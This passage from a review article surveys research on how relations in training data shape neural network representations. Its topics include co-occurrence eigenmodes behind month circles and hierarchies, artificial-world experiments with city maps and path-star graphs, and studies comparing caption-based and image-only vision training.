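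Places are harder to treat exactly because cities and states are not evenly spaced. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance and calculated the eigenmodes numerically. The strongest eigenmodes vary slowly across the map, and the embeddings of the state names show similar patterns.

### Removing the relations between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on phrases such as "from January to March" by removing the relations between months. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix rather than the text. For every pair of months, they replaced the real co-occurrence with the value that chance predicts, which sets the entry in M* to 0. Deleting whole sentences would be somewhat harsher, because it would also remove some of the counts that link months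 to other words.

The vocabulary had 25,000 words and the embeddings had 1,000 dimensions. After the researchers erased the co-occurrence values between months, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between them even came close to the erased values.

Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August", so each month has a characteristic set of words that appear with it, and neighbouring months have overlapping sets. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which aren't seasonal, were not.

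An extension of the seasons example shows why the size of the embedding matters. We add one companion word for each season, such as "snow", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", and give it the same relations as its season. We then set the relations between different season names to 0 and change nothing else. The positive eigenvalues of the new table are 3.56, 2, 2 and 1. A three-dimensional embedding keeps the three strongest modes, which place the season names in the same square as before. The fourth mode involves only the season names and reflects only the deletion. Adding it turns the square into the tetrahedron. A small embedding therefore restores the deleted relations because it has too few dimensions to include the fourth mode.

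The effect is stronger with a realistic vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues show that in a model where the time of year influences N words, the seasonal eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N. The deletion alters only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, so the strong modes hardly change. Karkada and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on analogies, in which Chiang and colleagues did delete the sentences containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". The embeddings still completed the analogies.

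This result makes it harder to test what relational data contributes. Removing every direct statement of a relation between two items from a dataset may not remove the relation, because the items can still be linked through everything else they appear with.

### Hierarchies

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the theory to categories such as "bird" and "animal", which form a tree instead of a line or a circle. The distance between two words is the number of steps between them in WordNet, and on average, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with this distance. In the paper's fit for organisms, each extra step reduces co-occurrence to about 29% of its previous value.

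For an idealised tree in which every category splits into two, the strongest eigenmode provably has the same sign for every word. The next strongest modes split the tree from the top down, separating plants from animals before birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues derived the same order from lists of attributes, but here the data consists only of which words appear near each other. Embeddings for many small trees sampled from WordNet matched the predicted modes much better than embeddings with shuffled words did.

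The theory also offers a simpler explanation for an earlier finding. Other researchers had observed that in a language model, the step from a category to one of its members, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly at right angles to the vector for the category itself. They thought this was useful because the model could then change the kind of animal without affecting whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in embeddings calculated from their co-occurrence formula alone, so the pattern isn't evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, though it may still be useful.

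### Other symmetries

In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane generalized the theory in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* to any group of rearrangements that leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged. In mathematics, a representation of such a group assigns a matrix to each rearrangement, so that doing two rearrangements in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller independent ones. They proved that the coordinates of the embeddings are entries of these irreducible matrices. For the months, the matrices are rotations, which give the circles again.

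They tested three cases. The fit in this table is the average cosine between each item's predicted and actual positions, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Items | Rearrangements | Predicted shape | Fit in embeddings from text or scores | Fit in a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Shifts around the calendar | Circles | 0.96 | – |
| 24 major and minor chords | Transposition and inversion | Two interleaved circles | 0.98 | 0.91 |
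| Stars and constellations | Rotations of the sky | Sphere, with finer waves on it | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The chords come from 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every note of a chord by the same interval, and inversion turns major chords into minor ones and back. A matrix that respects both symmetries has only 19 free parameters instead of 300, yet it accounts for 82% of the variation in the measured co-occurrence matrix. In the strongest plane, moving a chord up by one semitone rotates it by 150 degrees, so chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart end up next to each other. This arrangement is the circle of fifths, and here it follows from how often the chords appear near each other.

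The stars are a more demanding case. Other researchers had found that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues predicted that this arrangement would also contain finer wave patterns, called spherical harmonics, in a definite order. These appeared in five of the seven models, including Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. In Mistral Large 2, however, the true angle between two objects explained only about half of the variation in how the model related them, and one of the model's strongest directions mainly separated stars from constellations.

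The text results for the sky show that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. Four stargazing guides totalling 131,000 tokens gave a recognisable sphere. In a Wikipedia sample 130 times as large, co-occurrence had almost no correlation with position in the sky, because words like "Leo" and "Aries" mostly appear there in other senses. But the researchers chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrence counts correlated with the positions, so this is weaker evidence than an unselected sample would give. The researchers' simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would produce a sphere as clear as the language model's.

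### From embeddings to large language models

All these theorems concern embedding models. They hold exactly only when the symmetry is exact, and the simplest versions also assume that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues give a version that allows for negative eigenvalues, and they attribute to these eigenvalues the theory's tendency to predict the relative sizes of the waves correctly but not their absolute size.

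Evidence indicates that large language models learn the same shapes. Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months, the curve of years and the map-like patterns for US states in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Nava and Wyart found the top-down splits of the tree in the vectors that a related model uses to score possible next words. Transformers that memorise artificial graphs also develop geometry that follows the graph's strongest eigenmodes.

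Word2vec's months form a circle even though the model never has to do calendar arithmetic, so the shape can appear without being useful for that task. This counts against the competing explanation that language models develop circles because circles are useful, for example because a model can find the month five months after November by rotating a vector. Usefulness could still influence how strongly a large model represents the circle, or whether later layers use it.

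A wave pattern in how a model represents numbers is, alone, weak evidence that the model has a usable concept. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that many kinds of language model represent numbers with waves of the same frequencies, but a probe can read off a number's remainder after division in only some of them. When the researchers progressively removed the co-occurrence of numbers with other text, the interactions between numbers, or the longer contexts, the waves persisted but the probes became less accurate.

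Transformers also change a word's representation to suit its context, mainly through attention, which mixes in information from earlier words. For example, "May" is both a month and a verb, but word2vec gives it a single vector, which is out of place in the circle formed by the other months. The same distortion appears in Gemma 2 2B when the model receives the word alone. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer and the word moves towards its place in the circle, a change that a fixed table of co-occurrences cannot explain.

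*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) predicts the average representation of 1,000 tokens at each layer from the model's own weights and the average attention from each common token to every other. In GPT-2, the predictions had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the real averages through the middle layers. Replacing the attention averages with co-occurrence counts made the predictions worse in all three models compared, although the counts predicted better than the other substitutes.

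Adler and colleagues replaced all of the attention in three sizes of the Pythia language model with its average. Early in training, this did not change how accurately the models predicted text. It began to reduce accuracy around the time when the models started to continue patterns from earlier in the same passage. Pairwise statistics therefore seem to describe what language models learn first, and they explain less about what the models later build on it.

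Such geometry could also have sources other than co-occurrence. In next-word prediction, the corresponding signal is the range of words that can follow a context, and Zhao and colleagues cite work showing that contexts with similar continuations get similar representations. Their own experiments lacked that signal because each input had only one correct answer, yet a temporary grouping by colour and shape still appeared.

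The largest gap is that the theory does not explain relations that have a direction, and neither does the theory of linear networks. The co-occurrence matrix is symmetric, so "A dog chases a man" and "A man chases a dog" add the same counts to it.

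## Experiments on artificial worlds with known structure

Natural data makes it hard to isolate a relation, as Karkada and colleagues found when they erased the direct links between the months. In an artificial world, researchers first decide all the facts, such as where cities lie on a map, and then generate the training data from them. They can change which relations appear in the data without moving the cities.

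Experiments on artificial worlds can show that relations in the training data cause differences in what networks learn. If two networks are trained the same way except for the relations in their data, any difference between them comes from those relations or from chance, and retraining from new random weights shows how much chance contributes. But the relations in these worlds are exact and complete, and most of the networks are tiny, so the size of an effect in these experiments is a poor guide to its size in a large network trained on captions or web text.

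### Similarity as the only target

In *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, Campbell and Cohen (2024) trained networks on pairs of greyscale shapes that varied in size and brightness. The target for each pair was a single number, the similarity of the two shapes, and did not specify their size or brightness.

They compared two designs that both start by turning each shape into a vector. The first calculates the distance between the two vectors and bases its answer on that distance. This is a simple relational bottleneck, since only the relation between the shapes reaches the output. The second, a standard network, passes both vectors to further trainable layers. The bottleneck network learned faster and developed one direction for size and another, at right angles, for brightness. In the standard network, the shapes lay on a curved surface without separate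 directions for size and brightness.

A right-angled triangle shows why the bottleneck has this effect. Suppose two shapes differ by 3 units in size and 4 in brightness, and the target distance is 5. A network that can only output a distance matches such targets if steps in size and brightness are at right angles to each other. A standard network can use a distorted arrangement and correct for it in later layers.

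Both networks received the same pairs and the same targets, so the relational data alone did not produce the separate dimensions. A second experiment used four-sided figures and compared the bottleneck network with SimCLR, a common self-supervised method for training vision models. A linear model using the bottleneck network's representations explained 89% of the variation in how regular the figures were, compared with 68% using SimCLR's. SimCLR's representations were better for identifying the type of figure, at 92% against 86%.

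### Seven ways to describe one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a world from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities and trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about them. Each city had a random number for a name. A typical training example was "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", where 769 is the distance in tenths of a degree. The transformers never received the coordinates, only questions and answers from one or more of seven tasks.

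| Task | Question | Arrangement of the cities after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A sheet |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of a group of others? | A diffuse cloud |
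| Perimeter | How long is the boundary of a shape with cities at its corners? | A sheet |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | None (the network did not learn the task) |

The arrangements come from plotting each network's representations of the cities along their directions of greatest variation. The arrangements look very different from one another, but a linear probe recovered the cities' coordinates well from every network except the one trained on crossing. Each network's arrangement formed in roughly the first 15% of training and persisted while the network's accuracy continued to improve.

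The information in the answers does not explain why the arrangements differ. A full list of distances determines the map, apart from its rotation and mirror image. The inside task determines less, because stretching the map in one direction would not change its answers. Yet the distance network's representations were the least similar to the others, as measured by CKA.

The form of a network's output may matter more. Campbell and Cohen's bottleneck network was also trained on a kind of distance, and it developed a clean, flat arrangement. Its output had to be the distance between two vectors, whereas Park's transformer had to write out digits, which it could do from many different arrangements.

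### Networks with no task in common

The CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48. Park then trained networks on two or three tasks at once and compared only those that shared no task. For example, a network trained on distance and triangle area could be paired with one trained on angle and compass. The average CKA of such pairs rose to about 0.85 in the deeper layers and was about the same for three tasks as for two. Networks trained on the same tasks starting from different random weights also became more alike.

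This fits an argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. However, the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the amount of data. Every network processed 42 million examples, but those trained on two tasks had two million distinct examples instead of one million. Training a network on two million distinct examples of a single task would help separate the two explanations. With a CKA of 0.85, the networks could also still differ in the finer details of the map.

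The crossing task shows that training on one relation can make another learnable. A network trained only on crossing stayed close to chance, but it learned crossing when trained on any of the other six tasks as well. Park suggests that the second task leads the network to form a map, which it can use to work out whether two lines cross.

A network trained on all seven tasks learned them all. Its two strongest directions of variation showed a recognisable map of the world without the use of a probe.

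### Adding a hundred invented cities

Park next invented 100 cities, called Atlantis, and placed them in the Atlantic Ocean. Their positions were fixed, so every question about them had a correct answer, and adding them changed no answer about the existing cities. Park then fine-tuned the seven-task network, continuing its training on 100,000 examples of a single task involving Atlantis, mixed with some of the old data. If the network used one map for everything, learning the new cities' positions from one task should have let it do the other six tasks with those cities too.

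Fine-tuning on angles improved the answers about Atlantis on all the tasks, while fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. Across pairs of tasks, the improvement correlated noisily with the CKA between networks trained from scratch on each task alone. The correlation is odd because Park fine-tuned a different network, which had learned all seven tasks together.

Park also fine-tuned on every pair of tasks. If two tasks combined their benefits, the network should do at least as well on each question as after fine-tuning on the better of the two alone. Networks fine-tuned on pairs that included distance often did worse. Park calls distance a divergent task, meaning that a network trained only on distance has a low CKA with networks trained only on one of the other tasks.

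Park fitted a linear probe to the network's representations of 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large after fine-tuning on pairs that included distance as after fine-tuning on other pairs. The network had stored the new cities away from the map it used for the old ones. A network trained with Atlantis from the beginning placed the invented cities as accurately as the real ones, so their location in the middle of an ocean was not the problem. The harm persisted in a network with about four times as many parameters.

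The order in which a network receives relations can therefore affect its concepts, even when the relations are all consistent. But only one of the seven tasks was divergent, and Park does not know why. A task's similarity to the others is also only correlated with its effect on new cities, so changing the similarity might not change the effect.

### Maps organised around the next move

Other networks learn about places from sequences of moves. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small networks to predict the steps of a random walk on a square grid. The walk had to finish at a given point after 20 steps. One version had two possible end points, and another had obstacles.

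Right after the attention step, the transformers' representations encoded the walker's position and the time elapsed. These representations were nearly identical across the versions, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97. The later layers turned them into predictions specific to each version, and the similarity dropped sharply. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, predicted the steps equally well but did not develop a separate stage for position. The data and the task were the same, so the difference came from the architecture.

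A larger example is a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues had found that it almost always chose legal turns, but that the street map implied by its routes was incoherent, and they concluded that it had not learned the city's layout. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. For 93% of streets, when they inserted the representation of an intersection and then a move, the correct next intersection was among the five that became most active.

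The similarity between two intersections' representations depended more on which moves were legal there than on how close they were on the map. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the 4,516 intersections into 104 groups, each with the same set of legal moves. For 91% of the intersections, the representation was closest to the average of its own group. Two intersections at opposite ends of Manhattan can therefore have similar representations if a taxi can leave both in the same directions. This abstraction is useful for predicting the next turn, although the data contains no label for it.

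It also reduces the errors that result when the network confuses two intersections, since a legal move at one is often legal at the other. The illegal moves mostly occurred on long routes unlike those in training, where the signal for the current intersection weakened and other signals interfered with it. A poor map drawn from a network's answers therefore does not prove that the network has learned a poor map.

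### Memorising the edges of a graph

The previous experiments all start from a world with a geometry, but a graph need not have one. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are joined by edges. A neural network can memorise these edges as isolated facts.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two ways to do this. In associative memory, every node has an arbitrary vector, unrelated to the others, and a separate matrix W stores the edges. The score for node v as the neighbour of node u is

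$$f(u,v) = \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W \approx \sum_{(a,b)\in E} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^{\top}$$

where Φ gives the vector of each node and E is the set of edges. The score is high only for nodes that share an edge. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves hold the information. The simplest version has no separate matrix:

$$f(u,v) = \Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$$

Nodes that are close in the graph then get similar vectors, even if no training example contains both.

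To tell the two apart, the researchers used a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node, the root. A small example has two paths, root–A1–A2–A3 and root–B1–B2–B3. Given the last node of a path, the network has to produce the whole path from the root. The first step is hard because, to choose between A1 and B1 on the way to A3, a network with associative memory has to work backward, looking up A2 from A3 and then A1 from A2. With ten steps and no hints about the intermediate nodes, learning to chain these lookups should be extremely difficult.

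Geometric memory makes the choice easy. The second-strongest eigenmode of this graph's table of edges gives each node the following value.

| A3 | A2 | A1 | Root | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |

No edge joins A3 and A1, but they have the same value because both are neighbours of A2. The network only has to pick the neighbour of the root that is most like A3.

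Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on all the edges of much larger graphs, and on the first step of the path to 75% of the end nodes. On some graphs, the transformers chose the first step for the remaining end nodes with up to 100% accuracy, and they did far better than chance on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The vectors of the first and last nodes of each path were more alike than those of nodes from different paths. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, gave similar results.

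### Four explanations that fail

Networks trained only on edges also arranged the nodes by path, so this arrangement does not require learning to find paths. After some further training on the first step, these networks could find paths they had never trained on.

The researchers also checked whether the networks had the capacity for associative memory. They froze the node vectors at random values in small networks and trained a single layer in between. These networks still memorised every edge, so associative memory was available to them. The geometry also appeared without the usual techniques that discourage a network from memorising its data.

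Geometric memory is not easier to learn either. In the small graphs, associative memory formed after about two training steps and geometric memory after about 100. Associative memory already fitted the data, but further training still rearranged the nodes.

The last explanation, that geometric memory takes less space, fits text better than path-star graphs. In text, a few general patterns can replace many separate facts. But a path-star graph has about as many edges as nodes, and no edge can be predicted from the others. The researchers calculate that associative memory is at most twice as complex as geometric memory in such graphs, and under some conditions the two are equally complex.

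Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix associative and geometric memory, but they do not know why the geometric kind dominates. They found a clue in a simpler network that has only one vector per node and cannot use associative memory. It learned mainly the strongest eigenmodes of the graph, and its geometry was cleaner than the transformer's. In the theory of word embeddings, a similar result arises because there are too few dimensions to keep every mode. Here the vectors had 100 dimensions, more than the number of nodes, and the weaker modes still faded.

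These results concern artificial graphs, in which every fact is an edge of the same kind. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) extends the idea to several kinds of fact. In its account, the vector for a subject is the sum of the vectors for its attributes, and a later layer selects the attribute needed to answer a question. Subjects that share attributes would then have similar vectors, as the canary and the salmon do in the linear network.

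### Relations that run in one direction

On large path-star graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to include every edge in both directions, so that the network learned to go from A1 to A2 and from A2 to A1. Language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often have trouble concluding that "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. The reversed edges may not be necessary in small graphs.

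Adding them makes the relation symmetric, so these experiments, like the theory of co-occurrence, do not show how a network represents an asymmetric relation such as chasing.

How the data presents a relation can determine whether a network learns to reverse it. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), researchers trained transformers on the effects of actions in artificial environments. Some actions undo each other, like a step left and a step right, and some have the same result in either order. Transformers trained to predict the state after each single action did no better than random guessing when applying these rules to new cases. Transformers trained to predict the result of several actions, without receiving the states in between, reached 94% for actions that undo each other and 98% for actions whose order does not matter.

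The researchers found the same tendency, though weaker, when they used language models and a network of facts from Wikidata, an online database. Training on chains of relations gave 45% accuracy on inverse relations and 73% on combined ones. One difference may be that a relation in Wikidata can lead to several answers, whereas each action in a simple environment leads to one state.

### Relations given in the prompt

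A language model can also learn new relations from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid. They generated a random walk between neighbouring squares and gave the resulting words to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. After enough words, the model gave high probability to the current word's neighbours as the next word. In its deeper layers, the average representations of the 16 words formed a grid.

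New relations did not always replace old ones. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two strongest directions still showed the normal week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model learned to predict the scrambled neighbours, so it had kept the arrangement from its original training and added a second one.

Park and colleagues proposed that the model first works out the structure of the graph and then uses it to predict the next word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Transformers have attention units, called heads. Some heads copy information from the previous word, and others find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve the word that followed. Together they can continue a walk by repeating pairs of words from earlier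 in the prompt, without working out the graph's structure.

The copying alone can create the geometry. Suppose the words on a large ring start with unrelated vectors of equal length, and each then receives half of each neighbour's vector. Neighbouring words then have a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart have 0.17, and more distant words stay at 0. Arditi did the same for the grid, adding the average of each word's neighbours to a random vector, and the grid appeared.

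Switching off heads in the real model supported this account. Without the 32 heads that most strongly look up earlier occurrences, accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained. Without the 32 that most strongly copy the previous word, accuracy fell to about 0.30 and the grid broke up. So the model can have the grid and still do the task badly. The simple account does not explain why the grid takes so many words to appear, since the copying starts at the beginning of the prompt.

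Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the model at once, in separate directions of its activation space. They argue that simple copying would have blended the two. They also added the average difference between grid and ring activations to the model's activations on a ring prompt, which moved its predictions 45% of the way towards the grid.

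The intervention is stronger evidence than the shapes, because Kowalyshyn and colleagues displayed the shapes along principal components, which are at right angles by construction. Their score for the distance between neighbouring words, where lower is better, also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 with a longer prompt. They conclude that the model probably combines copying with some representation of the overall graph.

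A model may represent a grid clearly and still make little use of it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the grids in four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. They then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and asked them to apply it to another word. Accuracy on the four-by-four grid was about 40%. For moves of one square, guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33%. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates instead, so the rule itself was not too hard.

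GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025 that write out their reasoning before they answer, had some success when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if a model has it but doesn't use it to answer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw a similar gap with path-star graphs. Transformers could handle graphs of thousands of nodes after memorising the edges in training, but failed on tiny graphs when the edges were given in the prompt.

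## Experiments that change the annotation and keep the images

With real photographs, the nearest equivalent to the experiments on artificial worlds is to train networks on the same images with different annotations, such as labels, tags or captions, or with none.

The images have to stay the same because they also affect what a network learns. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) searched networks for detectors, units that respond to something recognisable, such as a dog or a striped texture. A network trained on captions had many object detectors. Networks trained without annotation, for example to add colour to grey photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The captions could explain the difference, but the caption network also had a different design and different training images. Among networks of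 the same design, the one trained to name scenes had more detectors than the one trained to name ImageNet's objects, probably because scenes contain many objects.

Most experiments that keep the images fixed measure transfer, meaning how well linear probes perform on datasets the network did not train on.

### Labels, tags and sentences

Sariyildiz and colleagues used 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. Each photograph has five captions and labels for the objects in it, drawn from 80 categories. Besides the networks trained on tags, they trained one network on the labels and others on whole captions. The table gives scores out of 100 for ResNet-50 networks on two other datasets, ImageNet and the smaller Pascal VOC, whose photographs also have object labels.

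| Training signal | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 80 object labels | 80.2 | 34.0 |
| 5,000 tags: nouns | 81.8 | 43.9 |
| 5,000 tags: nouns and adjectives | 82.3 | 44.5 |
| 5,000 tags: nouns, adjectives and verbs | 82.6 | 43.9 |
| Whole sentences (two designs) | 87.3–87.5 | 47.9–51.9 |

The largest gain on ImageNet came from replacing the 80 labels with 5,000 nouns, which name more things. Adding adjectives and verbs made little difference on either dataset. The vocabulary stayed at 5,000 words, so each added verb displaced a rarer noun or adjective.

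Training on whole sentences brought a further gain, but the gain is hard to attribute to sentence structure. During training, BERT, a language model trained on text, processed a caption with one word hidden, and the image network supplied visual information to help identify the word. The hidden words were always nouns, adjectives or verbs, so the network never had to predict a preposition such as "on" or "under". BERT's knowledge of which words have similar meanings also influenced the training. The sentence networks also started from the weights of a network already trained on tags, and then processed about 20 times as many training examples as the tag networks had.

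A more capable text component could make the image network worse. Without the image, BERT correctly guessed 26% of the hidden words from the rest of the caption. In one design, using two layers instead of one to combine text and image raised the share of correct words from 65% to 67%, but lowered the image network's ImageNet score from 50.6 to 46.6. Sariyildiz and colleagues suggest that the added layers took over work that the image network would otherwise have done.

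The gains also depended on the architecture. With VGG16, an older design, the best ImageNet scores were 50.6 for labels, 51.7 for tags and 52.2 for sentences. All the VGG16 networks had first learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, which may have narrowed the differences.

Later work with much larger datasets suggests that naming what is in an image is enough for a network to learn recognition. *CatLIP* (2024) extracts the nouns from web captions, maps them to WordNet categories and trains a classifier on them. It reports CLIP-level recognition accuracy with training 2.7 times as fast. *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (2024) uses the caption's words as labels, ignoring their order, and reports that this method benefits more from scale than CLIP does on zero-shot classification and two sets of questions about images.

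CLIP-style training may not make full use of the words in a caption. To recover details that standard CLIP training often overlooks, *SuperCLIP* (2025) adds a second task in which the image encoder predicts every word in the caption, with rare words weighted more heavily.

### What makes a caption useful

Comparing tags with sentences cannot show what a network would learn from the images alone, because both are annotations. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compares training with captions to training on images alone, using two methods that work in nearly the same way. SimCLR trains a network to match two distorted versions of the same photograph and to tell them apart from the other photographs in the batch. CLIP-style training replaces one of the two versions with a caption. The researchers trained both on COCO with a ResNet-50 image encoder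 and the same image distortions, then averaged the accuracy of linear probes on 12 other datasets.

| Training signal for the COCO images | Average accuracy on 12 other datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Object labels, with ordinary classification | 47.2 |
| No annotation (SimCLR) | 56.0 |
| One human caption per image | 57.5 |
| Five machine paraphrases of a human caption | 58.9 |
| One artificial caption listing all the labelled objects | 59.2 |
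| Five human captions per image | 61.3 |

The artificial captions contain only the object labels, put into sentences with one fixed term for each object, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the training method from that of the annotation's content. The network trained on these captions scored 12 points higher than the classifier trained on the labels themselves. Most of the gap between labels and five human captions therefore came from the training method rather than from additional facts about the photographs. On new COCO images, however, the classifier had the best score of all. Its representations suited the 80 categories it had learned but were less useful for other categories, as one would expect if classification doesn't reward a network for keeping other distinctions.

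The artificial captions also did better than a single human caption. Human captions mention only some of the objects and use different words for the same thing. Making the artificial captions less complete lowered the score from 59.2% to 57.7%, and also varying the terms at random lowered it to 56.6%.

Giving the network several captions per image reduced this problem. Some of the benefit came without new information about the images, since paraphrases from a language model that had no access to the photographs also helped. But training on five human captions still did about two points better than training on five artificial ones. Human captions therefore contain something useful beyond the object labels. This could be relations, but could also be colours, actions or objects outside the 80 categories.

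Captions from the web, including those on the image-sharing site Flickr, are often less descriptive. On 100,000 Flickr images, SimCLR reached 55.5%, while CLIP-style training with the original captions reached only 34.7%. The researchers then kept the images and replaced the captions with descriptions written by BLIP, a model that generates captions. The score for CLIP-style training rose to 54.8% with one caption per image and to 58.8% with five. The initial gap was therefore due to the captions, although BLIP's descriptions also reflect what it had learned from other images and texts.

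With small datasets, training with captions produced worse representations than training on images alone. Captions began to help at about 50,000 images for COCO, 200,000 for a filtered web dataset called Conceptual Captions and 500,000 for the Flickr images. Above these sizes, giving SimCLR more images did not close the gap. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that a caption can be worth more than any number of images, but their largest training sets had two million images and their tests covered only object recognition. CLIP-style training also still differed from SimCLR in some respects, such as using a separate text encoder and only half as many mismatched examples per batch.

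### Robustness comes from the images

The original CLIP's most striking advantage over earlier networks was that it lost less accuracy on unusual pictures, such as sketches or objects in unexpected places. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its mix of images, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the CLIP-style penalty.

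A more accurate network usually does better on unusual pictures too, so the researchers corrected for ordinary accuracy. They fitted a curve β to networks trained on ImageNet, predicting accuracy on the unusual pictures from accuracy on ordinary ones. The effective robustness of a network f is its height above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{unusual}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

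Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while the original CLIP models lose about 6.

Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP-style model on the photographs with this text, and a classifier with the same image encoder on the same photographs with their ImageNet labels. The CLIP-style model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the classifier, and its effective robustness was no higher than that of ordinary ImageNet networks. Across all the experiments, robustness improved by a large amount only when the training images changed.

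Language therefore helped indirectly, because captions usually come with web images, while labelling a varied collection of those images with consistent categories is difficult. In a second experiment, the researchers trained SimCLR on 15 million Flickr images, then fine-tuned it on labels they obtained by searching the captions for ImageNet category names. The fine-tuned model matched the accuracy of CLIP-style training without using a language model.

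The Flickr text also shows how much naming the correct category matters. With titles alone, the CLIP-style model scored 26.2% on ImageNet. Adding the descriptions raised this to 27.8%, and adding the tags raised it to 31.5%, even though tags have no grammar. The tags include the category's name for 74% of the photographs, compared with 52% for the titles and 29% for the descriptions.

This result does not directly contradict the theory of Xue and colleagues, in which captions make a model more robust by mentioning things in the background. The theory predicts no such benefit when captions leave out too much, as Flickr text often does. For example, one photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night". More thorough captions might still improve robustness, but Fang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this effect did not produce the original CLIP's advantage.

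### Captions or no annotation on ten million images

By 2025, systems that answer questions about pictures usually used image encoders from CLIP-style training, which did better than encoders trained without captions. However, the CLIP-style encoders had often learned from up to 100 times as many images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed that difference by training a CLIP-style model and a model using DINO, a self-supervised method, on the same ten million web images for 20 epochs. Both models were vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches, and both were trained with the same optimiser. Only the CLIP-style model received the captions.

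| Test | With captions (%) | Images only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Questions about text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| Questions about documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 |

The first five rows come from linear probes. For the last two, the researchers connected each encoder to a language model and trained the combination to answer multiple-choice questions.

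The two networks were equally good at ImageNet's broad mix of categories and equally robust on ImageNetV2, which supports the conclusion of Fang and colleagues. But the network trained with captions was 20.6 points better at telling car models apart and 9.3 points better with bird species. Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps networks distinguish visually similar categories. The network trained on images alone did slightly better with the flowers, which doesn't fit this pattern.

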